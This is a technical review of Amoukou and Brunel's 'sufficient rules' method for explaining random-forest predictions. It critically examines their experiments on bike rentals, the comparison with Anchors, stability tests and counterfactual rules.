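The condition on X₅ has widened from 0.68 to any positive value, which matches how the model uses it. X₃ and X₄ stay in narrow bands because their sum is the output. Anywhere in the box, that sum is within 0.41 of the original −8.05. The exact limits also depend on where the forest happened to split. The band for X₄ is more than four times as wide as the band for X₃, although the two features have equal effects on the output.

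This rule applies to hardly any other inputs. Given the distribution of the features, only about 3 inputs in 100,000 fall inside the box, so we expect fewer than one among the 10,000 training records. The rule is mainly useful for showing that only the sign of X₅ matters.

### Predicting bike rentals from rules

Nobody knows the correct explanations for real data, so Amoukou and Brunel tested whether their rules could predict outcomes. They used 10,886 records of bike rental demand in Washington, D.C., and grew a forest on three quarters of them. They then combined the rules for the training records into one model. Each rule predicts the average outcome of the training records that satisfy it, and if several rules apply, the model uses the most accurate one.

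One rule predicts 20 rentals at 6 a.m. on a working day, with an average error of 12. Another predicts 192 rentals at 9 a.m. from May onwards in years up to 2011, with an average error of 30. Both rules are easy to read, but the first has an average error equal to 60% of its prediction.

The combined rules used 4.5 features on average and had a mean absolute error of 29 rentals, compared with 25 for the forest. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that the rules perform as well as the forest. However, the forest's error is for the whole test set, whereas the rules cover only 78% of it and make no prediction for the rest. A fair comparison would use the forest's error on the same 78%, which they do not report. If the forest's average error on the uncovered cases were 40, for example, its error on the covered ones would be about 21, and the gap would be about eight rentals instead of four.

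The thesis says the rules came from the test set, while the original paper says they came from the training set. The paper's version seems more likely. A rule always covers the instance it explains, so rules built from the test set should have covered nearly all of it.

Two smaller experiments with classifiers have the same problem. On diabetes records, the combined rules were 98% accurate on the 81% of cases they covered, while the forest was 92% accurate on all cases. If the forest was correct on about 66% of the uncovered cases, it was also 98% accurate on the covered ones, so the result does not show that the rules are better. On breast cancer records, the rules were 95% accurate on the 92% of cases they covered, and the forest was 96% accurate on all cases.

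### Comparison with Anchors

Amoukou and Brunel compared sufficient rules with Anchors for explaining a random forest's predictions on three datasets: Compas (criminal reoffending), Nhanesi (a US health survey) and Attrition (employees leaving a company). In the table, accuracy is how often test cases that satisfy a rule have the same output as the instance the rule explains, and length is the number of features in the rule.

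| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Mean length | Longest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Sufficient rules | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 7 |
| Compas | Anchors | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.83 | 11 |
| Nhanesi | Sufficient rules | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.30 | 7 |
| Nhanesi | Anchors | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1.80 | 16 |
| Attrition | Sufficient rules | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 9 |
| Attrition | Anchors | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 21 |

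Sufficient rules had higher coverage than Anchors on all three datasets, and on Compas and Nhanesi they were also more accurate and shorter. Amoukou and Brunel write that their method "consistently outperforms Anchors on all datasets", but this overstates the result on Attrition, where accuracy is tied and the average Anchors rule is shorter.

That average of 0.82 also means that at least 18% of the Anchors rules for Attrition have no conditions. These rules explain very little. They apply to everyone and can reach the target only when the forest gives nearly everyone the same output.

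In the paper's table, the longest rule has 11 features for Compas and 21 for Attrition, but the text gives 12 and 23. The thesis repeats this discrepancy, which is too small to affect the comparison.

Most rules from either method are short. On Nhanesi, 71% of Anchors rules and 78% of sufficient rules have a single feature. The methods differ mainly in how often they produce long rules, as 5.5% of Anchors rules have more than five features, compared with 0.4% of sufficient rules. Most users would notice little difference in length, but a few could get an Anchors rule with a dozen conditions.

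The gap was much larger in the test with the reversing feature Z₁, where the correct features are known. Anchors rules had 10 features on average, compared with 2 for sufficient rules. Irrelevant features made up 48% of those in the Anchors rules, which still left out a fifth of the relevant ones.

All these tests favour sufficient rules because the model being explained was itself a random forest, whose decision boundaries another forest can easily reproduce. The rules' advantage might be smaller for a neural network.

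### Small changes to the instance

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes a lot when the instance changes slightly. To measure this, Amoukou and Brunel made 50 copies of each of 100 test instances from each dataset, altering each copy too little to affect the prediction. They then counted how many different rules each instance and its copies received.

| Dataset | Different rules per instance, Anchors | Different rules per instance, sufficient rules |
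|---|---|---|
| Compas | 10 | 1.5 |
| Nhanesi | 6.83 | 1.1 |
| Attrition | 14 | 1.13 |

Much of the variation in Anchors' rules comes from its random sampling. On Compas, it gave 7 different rules on average even when the copies were identical to the instance, so drawing more samples might make it more stable. Sufficient rules are stable partly by design, because the search for a rule starts from the instance's cell of the forest, and a small change to the instance usually leaves it in the same cell.

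The published standard deviations for Anchors are as high as 139, which is impossible because an instance and its 50 copies can have at most 51 different rules. They are probably variances, in which case the true standard deviations are about 8 to 12. Some instances would still receive only a few different rules and others dozens.

A method that gave everyone the same rule would be perfectly stable, even if the rule were inaccurate. The stability test is still informative together with the earlier table, where sufficient rules were at least as accurate as Anchors.

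### Conflicting rules and later work

The published evidence for sufficient rules still seems to come only from Amoukou and Brunel. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of Anchors on text, describes sufficient rules as similar to Anchors but extended to regression. It does not test them.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) provides more independent evidence about Anchors. It generated Anchors rules for three datasets, with four kinds of model each, and looked for pairs of overlapping rules that give opposite predictions. It found such conflicts in every case, least often for random forests and most often for logistic regression.

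A guarantee at every point would prevent some of these conflicts. If two sufficient rules use the same features and δ is above 0.5, they cannot overlap and give opposite decisions, because both decisions would need a probability above 0.5 at the same point. Rules that use different features can still conflict. One rule might guarantee a yes for 90% of applicants with high incomes, and another a no for 90% of applicants with large debts. Some applicants have both, so the two rules can overlap. This is why the combined model for bike rentals needed a way to choose between overlapping rules.

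Ibrahim Amoukou later used the same kind of forest estimate in the thesis for *counterfactual rules*, which describe how to change a decision instead of what keeps it the same. The method looks for the fewest features that are likely to change the decision when the others stay fixed, and then finds suitable ranges for them. In an invented example, a 20-year-old who earns 35,000 and works 25 hours a week is refused a loan. The rule is that the applicant would probably get the loan with a salary of 40,000–50,000 and 35–50 hours of work a week. A range is more practical than an exact target because people can rarely change their circumstances by a precise amount.

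On credit data from the company FICO, these counterfactual rules changed 98% of decisions in one class and 94% in the other. Two earlier methods, AReS and CET, changed 34% and 1%, and 76% and 0%, respectively. However, the advice from the counterfactual rules would be harder to follow, because they changed five features on average, while the earlier methods changed only one or two.
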